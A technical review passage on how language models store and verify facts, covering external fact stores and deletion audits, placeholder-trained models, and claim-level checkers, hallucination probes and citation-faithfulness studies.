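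L_match = −(1/2B) ∑ᵢ [ ln ( exp(fᵢ·qᵢ/τ) / ∑ₖ exp(fᵢ·qₖ/τ) ) + ln ( exp(qᵢ·fᵢ/τ) / ∑ₖ exp(qᵢ·fₖ/τ) ) ]

Both terms work like the loss for dense retrievers. The first compares a fact's vector with every question in the batch, and the second compares a question's vector with every fact. The constant τ is 0.07, which magnifies small differences between dot products. Suppose the batch has only two questions, and a fact's vector has a dot product of 0.8 with the right one and 0.6 with the wrong one. The right question gets a probability of 0.95, and the first term contributes a loss of 0.06.

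The questions are needed only in training. To build the store, the researchers ran the trained model over the corpus and saved its vector at every marked fact, together with the marked words. Two passages that give Napoleon's birth date in different words should have similar vectors, because training pulled both towards the same kind of question.

The standard store holds about 240 million spans from Wikipedia. A larger one also includes educational web pages from the FineWeb-Edu corpus and holds about 2.2 billion. The annotation is imperfect. In a check of 790 marked spans, 89 percent were real facts that had not already been marked, and for 76 percent the span, question and answer were all correct.

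The next table gives results, in percent, for models with 360 million parameters. Feldman and colleagues rebuilt the original LMLM with better annotation to make the comparison fair, but they trained it only on Wikipedia, while the other models also trained on web pages. SimpleQA Verified is the set of difficult short questions mentioned earlier.

| Model | TriviaQA | PopQA | SimpleQA Verified | T-REx |
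|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twin without a store | 18.6 | 18.9 | 1.3 | 50.5 |
| Twin with RAG | 42.5 | 33.9 | 15.3 | 86.4 |
| LMLM, rebuilt | 15.6 | 26.6 | 5.6 | 47.4 |
| Co-LMLM | 36.9 | 50.6 | 21.7 | 54.5 |
| Co-LMLM, store switched off | 9.2 | 17.3 | 0.5 | 33.3 |
| Co-LMLM with RAG | 48.8 | 51.8 | 27.8 | 86.5 |

Co-LMLM scored 21.7 percent on SimpleQA Verified, which Feldman and colleagues note is in line with GPT-4o mini and higher than Claude Sonnet 4.5. But Co-LMLM could search 240 million text spans, while the other models had to answer from memory, so the comparison is weak evidence of which model is better. Without its store, Co-LMLM scored 0.5 percent. Its counterpart, an ordinary small model, scored 15.3 percent when given four Wikipedia passages. The score also gives no credit for abstention. The best closed-book models, such as Gemini 3 Pro, did far better on the original SimpleQA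 questions.

The comparison with RAG is more informative, and its results are also mixed. Co-LMLM did better on rare entities and on SimpleQA Verified, while RAG did better on TriviaQA's general quiz questions and on T-REx. Using both gave the best score on every test, though only narrowly on PopQA and T-REx, so the two may be more useful together than as alternatives.

Using a vector as the query also seems to help. Feldman and colleagues trained a version that wrote out a question before each search, and it scored only 7.5 percent on SimpleQA Verified. That version took about 29 milliseconds to form a query, compared with 2 for the vector. The drawback is that people can't read the vector, so they can see what Co-LMLM retrieved but not what it searched for, as they could with a written lookup such as "Napoleon, Birth Date".

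Co-LMLM can retrieve the wrong fact when a name is ambiguous. When asked who wrote *Rage*, it retrieved and repeated "Bob Woodward". Woodward did write a book with that title, but the expected answer was Jonathan Kellerman, and at least three other authors have also used the title. When asked who directed a film called *The Photo*, it retrieved the name of a cinematographer and went on to describe a photographic magazine. The model made 45 errors in a sample of 100 PopQA questions. In 32 of them the search returned the wrong result, in 12 the model didn't search, and in one it misused a correct result.

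Forcing a search before every answer helped on most tests and raised the SimpleQA Verified score to 27.6 percent. But on the full set of 1,399 PopQA questions, it corrected 101 answers and made 63 correct ones wrong.

### Editing and deleting facts

Correcting a fact in an external store should only require editing its entry, as it did in KGLM's graph. Deleting a fact should be just as simple, which would be useful when someone demands that a company remove their personal data.

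Zhao and colleagues tested deletion on TOFU, a benchmark with 200 invented authors and 20 questions about each. A model passes if it forgets some of the authors and becomes statistically indistinguishable from a model that never trained on them. After they deleted the entries for 5 percent of the data, the model passed without getting worse at anything else measured, while a leading method that retrains the weights made its model less useful. Co-LMLM also passed.

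But TOFU produces a single result for the whole set of deleted facts. Raeesi and Roed (2026), in *Auditing Forgetting in Limited Memory Language Models*, tested facts one by one. They asked the 382-million-parameter LMLM each question with the full database, with the fact deleted, and with the fact deleted and lookups switched off. A correct answer with lookups off must come from the model's weights or a lucky guess. If the model answers correctly with the fact deleted but not with lookups off, the answer must come from something else in the database.

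They used the original database and 12 small ones of their own, about countries, politicians and sports. Some of these contained traps. For each fact they deleted the entry along with every version that matched it under a list of aliases. The audit covers 12,228 deletions in its own count, which come from about 2,000 facts asked in six wordings each. The table gives the percentage of right answers:

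| Database | What it contains besides the plain fact | Before deletion | After deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original LMLM database | Millions of other triples | ≈ 46 | 0.7 |
| Base | Nothing | ≈ 33 | 3.7 |
| Alias | The fact under other names only, with no plain version | ≈ 33 | 6.2 |
| Collision | Similar facts with different answers | ≈ 46 | 7.2 |
| Noise | Other facts with the same answer | ≈ 33 | 13.6 |

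With lookups switched off, the model gave the deleted answer in 0.11 percent of cases, about 14 in all. Nearly all the answers that survived deletion therefore came from the database.

After a fact is deleted from the database, a search can return a similar entry that leads the model to the deleted fact or to a false answer. Raeesi and Roed deleted the triple (United States, capital, Washington, D.C.), but their Noise database still had a triple giving Washington, D.C. as the seat of government of the "Government of United States". The deletion missed this triple because it has a different subject and relation, and so is not an alias of the first. When the model looked up the capital, the search returned the remaining triple and the model answered correctly. In the Collision database, the nearest remaining entry was about the largest city, and the model answered "New York City".

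The 13.6 percent is an average of very different results. In the Noise database on countries, about 35 percent of the answers were still right after deletion, and 46 percent when the question was direct. In the politicians database, the rate was almost zero, but the model had hardly answered anything correctly there before deletion either, and the same was true of two of the sports databases. The averages for the small databases therefore understate how often answers stay right after deletion when lookups work properly.

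Raeesi and Roed also had the program return the closest entry even when none was similar enough to the query, which affects the audit's result in the opposite direction. Zhao and colleagues' program returns "unknown" in that case, which would presumably block some of the near matches. The 0.7 percent for the original database comes from only 100 facts and amounts to 4 answers out of 600.

The 0.11 percent figure is impressive but needs some care because it measures recall, and the WikiProfile results showed that a model can store a fact that it fails to produce. A model trained to look everything up may be especially bad at answering when it cannot do so. The audit also did not include an otherwise identical model trained in the ordinary way for comparison, and a model this small might have been unable to give many of the answers either. On T-REx, the same model still completed 38.5 percent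 of the sentences with its database switched off. Many of those blanks are easy to guess, but the result does not suggest that the model had memorised nothing.

The practical difficulty in honouring a deletion request is finding every entry that could reveal the answer. Raeesi and Roed suggest deleting everything within a certain similarity of the original entry, or storing each fact once and pointing all its aliases to that record. The second option amounts to adding entity links to the database. Correcting a fact is difficult for the same reason, since an editor who changes one copy of a birth date leaves the others in place. The problem could be worse in Co-LMLM's store, where one fact may appear in many spans, none labelled with a subject or relation.

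### Names as placeholders

In *Knowledgeless Language Models* (July 2026), Cohen, Lechtenbörger and colleagues took a more drastic approach and removed names from the training text altogether. A program replaces each name with a placeholder that gives its type and a number, so that "Jordan plays for Chicago" might become "PERSON1 plays for ORG1". A repeated name keeps its placeholder within a document, but the same placeholder stands for a different name in the next document, so the model cannot connect facts about Jordan across documents. Dates and other numbers stay in the text.

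Before the model answers a question, the same program replaces the names in the question and any accompanying documents with placeholders. The model answers using the placeholders, and the program puts the names back.

The design of the experiment is fairly clean. For every knowledgeless model, the researchers trained an ordinary one with the same architecture, amount of data, tokenizer and training settings. Without documents, the knowledgeless models' accuracy fell to nearly the level of random guessing. With the relevant evidence supplied, they did better than their twins. These are the results for the pair with 1.7 billion parameters and 20 billion tokens of training text:

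| Test | Task | Ordinary model | Knowledgeless model |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAMA | Completing factual statements | 38.9 | 45.6 |
| SQuAD | Answering questions about a passage | 49.8 | 56.7 |
| Natural Questions | Answering real search queries | 25.9 | 30.6 |
| FEVER | Checking claims against evidence | 86.0 | 95.1 |
| HaluBench | Detecting hallucinations | 70.4 | 80.3 |

The advantage remained when the documents came from a keyword search and could be incomplete. With half as much training text, accuracy rose from 35.7 to 44.9 percent on Natural Questions and from 52.8 to 63.4 percent on TriviaQA. Cohen and colleagues report a relative gain of 20 to 25 percent on all the datasets, but on FEVER it was about 6 percent (from 79.6 to 84.2). The knowledgeless models also abstained more often, for example on 19 percent of Natural Questions compared with 11 percent.

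Cohen and colleagues conclude that a model with little knowledge of its own relies more on evidence. This is plausible, and it would help with models that ignore a document in favour of memorised facts. But placeholders may also make the task easier. If a passage mentions three people, the answer to a "who" question is one of three short symbols, and the model never has to spell out an unfamiliar name. The researchers report that other ways of disturbing the training text, such as shuffling the entities, helped only a little, and that the pattern held when they varied the use of placeholders at answer time. The format could therefore account for part of the gain, but probably not all of it.

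The study also tested only small models, with between 135 million and 3 billion parameters. Because the models had seen so little text, Cohen and colleagues fine-tuned each one on each benchmark's own training questions, so the results do not show how a general assistant would behave. The program that detects names missed an estimated 10 to 13 percent of them, based on 50 documents. It also gives "Barack Obama" and "President Obama" different placeholders, as if they were two people. Two people who share a name in one document would presumably get the same placeholder, because the program does not link names to entities.

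### Memory tables inside the model

Some developers use "memory" for a different design, in which the model keeps its facts but stores more of them in large tables. *Memory layers* contain many trainable pairs of vectors, called keys and values. For each token, the layer finds the few keys that best match the token's vector and adds the corresponding values to that vector. *Engram*, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, uses the last few tokens of the text to select rows from its table. Both designs use only a tiny part of the table for each token, so the table can be very large without making the model much slower.

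Such tables can improve predictions and factual accuracy, but as Feldman and colleagues note, nobody can directly read or edit them. Each row is a list of numbers adjusted during training, with no label to show which facts it affects, so an editor who wanted to correct Napoleon's birth date couldn't tell which rows to change. The tables also don't distinguish between entities that share a name. In Engram, the words "Michael Jordan" select the same rows whichever man the text is about, and the rest of the network has to determine which one is meant.

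These tables are an extension of the weights, and they address the limit on how much a model can store. LMLM and Co-LMLM are designed instead to make facts visible and removable. A model could in principle have both a table for common facts and an external store for rare or changing ones.

### What reasoning may lose

A model that doesn't store facts in its weights can use them only if it looks them up. This matters little when the question names the fact, as "When was Napoleon born?" does, but it matters more when the useful fact is one nobody has mentioned. A historian who reads that Napoleon signed a letter in Paris in July 1815 may notice that he had left the city by then. A model that stores no dates would miss the discrepancy unless something else triggered a lookup.

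The same applies to errors in the database. If it gives Napoleon's birth year as 1869, an ordinary model has some chance of detecting the conflict with facts it memorised in training, but an LMLM that relies entirely on lookups would have less to compare the date with.

How serious this is depends on which facts are moved out of the model's weights. The 2025 version of the LMLM paper intends only specific knowledge, such as the name of Napoleon's mother, to go into the database, and not common knowledge, such as the fact that he had a mother. Zhao and colleagues tested how much specific knowledge to move by training versions that kept different shares of the annotated facts out of the weights, starting with those hardest for an ordinary model to learn. Moving more facts consistently improved factual accuracy and did not harm performance on tests of general language understanding.

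Co-LMLM's results on such tests are similar. On five sets of mostly common-sense questions, the version trained on web text averaged 55.1 percent and its twin 55.0 percent. When trained only on Wikipedia, Co-LMLM scored slightly lower than its twin, at 40.6 percent compared with 41.8 percent.

However, these tests would not reveal the problem described above, because they rarely require a model to combine facts about particular people or places. The 2025 paper states that questions needing several connected facts are outside LMLM's scope and better suited to RAG. In principle, a model could use the result of one lookup in the next, but the LMLM results do not show how well it would do this.

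None of these experiments came near the scale of a leading model. The main LMLM had 382 million parameters and Co-LMLM had 360 million, while the largest open models have more than a trillion. Co-LMLM's web text came to 90 billion tokens, about 1.5 percent of Olmo 3's training mix. If Olmo 3's full mix produced facts at the same rate, the store would need well over 100 billion entries, many of them duplicates.

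Small models also have the most to gain, because they can store so little. Leading models, by contrast, had already encoded nearly all the facts in WikiProfile and mainly had trouble recalling them. A lookup could help with recall too, but that benefit would come from having a database, which a model that has already been trained can also use through a search tool. Keeping the facts out of the weights would still make deleting them cleaner.

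A further obstacle for Co-LMLM is that the keys in its store are the model's own internal vectors, which change during fine-tuning. Developers of commercial models train them extensively after pre-training, and might have to rebuild the store each time. Feldman and colleagues leave open how to adapt the existing store instead.

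## Checking an output claim by claim against entities and sources

All the remedies described so far can fail, so developers can also check a text after the model has written it. A typical checker works in five steps:

1. It splits the text into *claims*, short statements that each contain one piece of information.
2. It rewrites each claim so that it stands alone. "He taught at Berkeley" becomes "Michael I. Jordan taught at Berkeley."
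3. It decides which entity the claim is about.
4. It looks for evidence about that entity in a trusted source.
5. It gives a verdict, such as "supported" or "not supported".

Language models do most of this checking. Many checkers skip the third step, so they can approve a biography that combines several people with the same name.

### FActScore

Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, turned such verdicts into a score. For a text y with a list of claims A, it is

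f(y) = (1/|A|) ∑ₐ 1[C supports a]

where |A| is the number of claims and C is the trusted source. The bracket equals 1 if C supports claim a and 0 otherwise. A model's FActScore is the average of f over its texts, leaving out the prompts it declined.

Suppose a model writes, "Dante was a poet who was born in Florence, wrote the *Divine Comedy* and died in Florence." This sentence contains four claims. Wikipedia supports the first three but gives Ravenna as the place of death, so the sentence scores 75 percent. Judging the sentence as a whole would show only that it contains an error.

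Three systems wrote biographies of 183 people, and annotators checked the claims against English Wikipedia. InstructGPT scored 42.5 percent, an early ChatGPT 58.3 percent, and Perplexity, which could search the web, 71.5 percent. ChatGPT's score fell from 80 percent for frequently mentioned people to 16 percent for those mentioned least.

The score doesn't measure how much a text covers. The 7-billion-parameter versions of two open models, Alpaca and Vicuna, both scored about 40 percent, but Alpaca's biographies had 17 claims on average and Vicuna's had 46.

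Human checking cost about $4 per biography, so Min and colleagues also automated it. For each of the three systems, at least one automatic checker came within 2 percentage points of the human score. But a checker can match the human score while misjudging many claims, if it wrongly approves about as many as it wrongly rejects. A checker based on ChatGPT judged single claims more accurately than one based on a small Llama model, yet its overall scores were often further from the human ones because it mostly erred by approving unsupported claims.

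### True claims, false biography

FActScore treats a text as accurate if each of its claims is accurate. *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies* (Chiang and Lee, 2024) showed that this fails when a text combines facts about different people who share a name. In one example, the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 wrote that Dick Hanley was born in 1936 and died in 1970. The birth date belongs to a swimmer and the death date to an American football figure. The text describes no real person, but it gets a FActScore of 100 percent because Wikipedia supports both dates.

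To measure how often this happens, they collected 500 ambiguous names, each shared by 4.6 Wikipedia entities on average. The models received five retrieved passages per name and had to write a biography from them. The passages came with page titles such as "Dick Hanley (swimmer)", which a model could have used to tell the people apart. One biography of "John Hemming" began by describing a historian of the Amazon, then gave him a second man's schooling and a third man's physics degree.

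Their corrected score, D-FActScore, puts claims in the same group if a reader would take them to be about the same person. It links each group Aᵢ to the entity that fits best, and checks the group's claims only against that entity's page Cᵢ:

D-FActScore(y) = (1/|A|) ∑ᵢ ∑ₐ 1[Cᵢ supports a], where the inner sum covers the claims a in Aᵢ

Here is how the two scores treat an invented biography of "Michael Jordan":

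| Claim | Supported by some Wikipedia page | Supported by the scientist's page |
|---|---|---|
| He is a computer scientist. | Yes | Yes |
| He took his doctorate in San Diego. | Yes | Yes |
| He taught at Berkeley. | Yes | Yes |
| He won six championships with the Chicago Bulls. | Yes | No |
| Score | FActScore 100% | D-FActScore 75% |

A text that described the scientist and the athlete separately would score 100 percent on both measures, because each man's claims would form their own group.

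Annotators scored 100 biographies from each of three models. The last two columns give averages per biography:

| Model | FActScore (%) | D-FActScore (%) | People a reader would count | People the facts came from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 98.3 | 92.1 | 2.2 | 2.3 |
| Tulu 2, 13 billion parameters | 91.9 | 83.2 | 1.3 | 1.7 |
| Llama 2, 13 billion parameters | 94.8 | 78.4 | 1.0 | 1.7 |

The correction moved Llama 2 from second place to last. Llama 2 copied sentences from the passages well, which raises a model's FActScore, but it almost always presented them as facts about one person. ChatGPT usually covered two people and kept their facts separate.

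The names were deliberately ambiguous and the models date from 2023, so these rates are a poor estimate of how often current chatbots merge different people. The flaw in the scoring method does not depend on the model. It also affects citation checks, since every sentence of a merged biography can correctly cite the page it came from.

Chiang and Lee automated their score with GPT-3.5. Its counts of the people in each text nearly matched the annotators' counts, but the automatic scores were 4 to 8 points too high.

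### How much detail a claim needs

Splitting a text into claims can create ambiguity. Gunjal and Durrett (2024), in *Molecular Facts*, give the example of a text about the Swedish footballer Ann Jansson that says "she" won a medal at the European Athletics Championships in 1986. If "she" is replaced with only "Ann Jansson", a checker may accept evidence about a namesake. "Ann Jansson, the Swedish footballer" prevents that. Adding her birth date and club would make the claim too specific, since a page about the right woman would not support it if the page omitted her birth date.

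A *molecular fact* is a claim with just enough detail to identify what it is about. Of the unambiguous versions of a claim, it is the one that the most documents would fully support. To write such claims, Gunjal and Durrett had GPT-4 Turbo decide whether a name was ambiguous, choose a distinguishing feature such as a profession, and add it to the claim.

They tested this on 726 claims from the biographies with ambiguous names. A verdict counted as right only if it matched the human label and rested on the right person's page. They also read 25 rewritten claims per method to see whether the added detail was neither too little nor too much. The figures are percentages:

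| Rewriting method | Right verdicts | Right verdicts on unsupported claims | Right amount of detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.7 | 22.4 | – |
| Cautious (from a checker called SAFE) | 73.4 | 31.9 | 24 |
| Simple instruction to add context | 76.2 | 33.6 | 16 |
| Molecular facts | 74.7 | 38.8 | 52 |

Adding context helped, and the simple instruction did slightly better overall than the more careful method. But even the best method detected fewer than four in ten unsupported claims, so better wording solves only a small part of the problem when the evidence includes pages about several namesakes.

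Metropolitansky and Larson (2025), in *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*, object that molecular facts rely on the rewriting model's own memory, which may supply a wrong detail. Their tool, Claimify, uses only the question and the surrounding text. It removes opinions and other unverifiable content, resolves ambiguous wording, then extracts the claims. If the context does not settle what a sentence means, Claimify extracts nothing from it. This avoids checking the wrong claim but leaves the sentence unchecked, which a user should not mistake for approval.

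They also propose a practical test for missing context: add all the available context and see whether the result of the check changes. Suppose a text calls Stephen Miller "the architect of Trump's controversial immigration policies", and a program extracts only "Miller has been described as an architect". A search might find a building architect called John Miller. The claim would be judged "supported" with or without the added context, but without it the evidence would be about the wrong man.

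In a test on 396 answers from Microsoft's Copilot, 99 percent of the claims Claimify extracted followed from the text, and they covered 88 percent of its verifiable details. About 81 percent of the claims were missing no context, or only context that made no harmful difference. The three rival methods reached 78 to 79 percent, so the improvement was small, and missing context could still lead to a different verdict or irrelevant evidence for roughly a fifth of Claimify's claims. GPT-4o both extracted and judged the claims, though the researchers checked samples by hand.

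### Catching invented names as the model writes

Checking one sentence can take dozens of searches and model calls, which is too slow to do while a model writes. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (Obeso, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) describes a faster detector that uses the model's internal vectors and needs no search. The detector builds on the finding that models have internal signals for familiar and unfamiliar names.

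To get training examples, researchers had several open models write long answers full of names, dates and citations. Claude 4 Sonnet then searched the web and labelled each entity as supported or not. A human annotator agreed with 84 percent of a sample of 50 labels. In a second check, the researchers inserted known errors into paraphrased Wikipedia passages. The labelling caught 80.6 percent of the errors and wrongly flagged 15.8 percent of the unchanged entities.

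The simplest detector is a *linear probe*, which calculates for each token i

pᵢ = σ(w · hᵢ + b)

Here hᵢ is the token's vector from a layer near the end of the model, and σ is the S-shaped function described earlier. Training adjusts only w and b. An entity's score is the highest pᵢ among its tokens, because an error may be in only one of them, such as the last digits of a year. A stronger version also trains *LoRA adapters*, which are small additions to the model's weights.

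On the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3, the linear probe scored 0.87 on the discrimination scale, where 0.5 is chance, and the version with adapters scored 0.90. A well-known alternative, which generates several answers and measures how much their meanings differ, scored 0.71. The version with adapters flagged 72 percent of invented entities when set to flag 10 percent of supported ones. In a text with 80 real entities and 20 invented ones, it would flag about 14 of the invented and 8 of the real, and miss 6 invented ones.

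That is useful for marking passages to check, but too unreliable for automatic refusals. When Obeso and colleagues used such a detector to stop a model before it gave a doubtful answer, errors fell meaningfully, but the model also gave only about half as many right answers.

The method is also designed for invented entities, so it can miss false relations between real ones. For example, "Michael I. Jordan played for the Chicago Bulls" is false, although both names are real. A biography that merges two people may contain no invented entity, and only a check against the right person's page would expose the error.

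### Links that do not support the claim

A reader can use a citation to check a claim if the cited page exists. According to *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026), commercial models and research agents fabricated 3 to 13 percent of the web addresses they cited.

A working link can still lead to a page that does not support the claim. Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, had 14 models write research reports with web search. A program then fetched the cited pages, and a language model judged whether each page was on the topic and whether it supported the claim. These are the results for five of the models, in percent:

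| Model | Link works | Page is on the topic | Page supports the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7 | 95.7 | 76.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.2 | 83.9 | 54.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1 | 80.7 | 48.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0 | 93.7 | 47.7 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3 | 87.4 | 38.9 |

A reader who only glances at the cited page will therefore usually be reassured, even when the page doesn't contain the specific claim. The last column probably understates the support somewhat, because the judge counted uncertain cases as unsupported and the program applied a citation at the end of a passage to all the uncited sentences before it. *DeepTRACE* (2025), an audit of public systems, reported different figures, with citation accuracy of 79.1 percent for GPT-5's deep research mode and 40 to 68 percent for ordinary AI search engines.

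When Onweller and colleagues let models search more by raising the limit on tool calls from 2 to 150, the share of supported claims fell from 79 to 17 percent for GPT-5.4 and from 80 to 58 percent for Claude Opus 4.6. They suggest that models confuse facts from different sources when there are too many to combine.

Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, found evidence for this by tracing errors through three open research systems. In these systems, some models summarise pages, others write notes, and an *orchestrator* assembles the report. The researchers compared each model's output with its own input. Models that summarised one document at a time made errors in 1 to 15 percent of sentences, while one that summarised several at once made errors in 62 percent. Combining documents could also merge facts about different entities with the same name, although the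 study did not test for that.

In Nvidia's AI-Q, one of the three systems, 84.7 percent of the errors in the final reports came from the orchestrator. About 31 percent of these were hallucinations, and the rest were missing or incomplete citations. The breakdown is approximate, because the automatic checker agreed with human labels on only 76 percent of 50 sentences.

### Citations the model did not use

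A cited page can support a claim that the model took from somewhere else. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) calls a citation *correct* if the document supports the statement, and *faithful* if the document also helped to produce it. A model may state that Berlin is the capital of Germany based on its training, and then search for a document to cite. That citation is correct but not faithful, and the answer might stay the same if someone edited the document.

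In one test, researchers copied a few words from a model's answer into a document that the model had not cited, then asked the question again. Command R+, which is trained to cite its sources, cited the altered document in up to 57 percent of cases.

In *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, Khan and Bhuyan (2026) repeated the test with a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, and added a comparison with unaltered passages. In one case, the model answered that Heath Ledger played the Joker and cited an article about Ledger. When they added four words from this answer to a plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model cited the summary instead, although the article was still available. The model switched citations like this for 9 to 15 percent of cited sentences on three sets of questions based on Wikipedia, and for 3 percent on a set based on other web pages. Three search agents that developers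 had built from the same model and rewarded for correct answers did no better.

Khan and Bhuyan conclude that roughly one citation in seven is unfaithful on the Wikipedia questions, but their test measures how often planting words in a passage leads a model to cite it, not how often ordinary citations are unfaithful. They also acknowledge that the model could be following its instructions, since the altered passage does contain the claim's words. The result does show that a model can choose a citation by matching words, and a passage about a different entity with the same name may match just as well.

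### Missing evidence and shared errors

"Not supported" means only that the checker found no support in its source. In a sample of 30 Perplexity claims that annotators had marked unsupported, Min and colleagues found seven that they could reject only after reading whole pages, often because Wikipedia did not mention something it would be expected to include. One was that the actor Kang Ji-hwan had donated to charities, which could well be true. In other cases, the evidence was on a different page than the one the annotators had read.

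The problem is greatest for people without a Wikipedia page, for whom a program has to do entity linking without a database. Chiang and Lee note that a program checking a doctoral student's biography would first have to work out which online profiles and papers belong to that student and which belong to namesakes.

A checker can also make the same mistakes as the generator. When ChatGPT judged claims from memory, it approved 82 percent of those in biographies written by InstructGPT and 90 percent of those in its own. Human annotators found support for only 42.5 and 58.3 percent, respectively. When ChatGPT had Wikipedia passages to read, it approved 48 and 65 percent.

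Retrieved evidence therefore removes most of this error, but it makes the checker depend on the source's accuracy. If the generator and the checker both use a web page with a false date, the checker will mark that date as supported.
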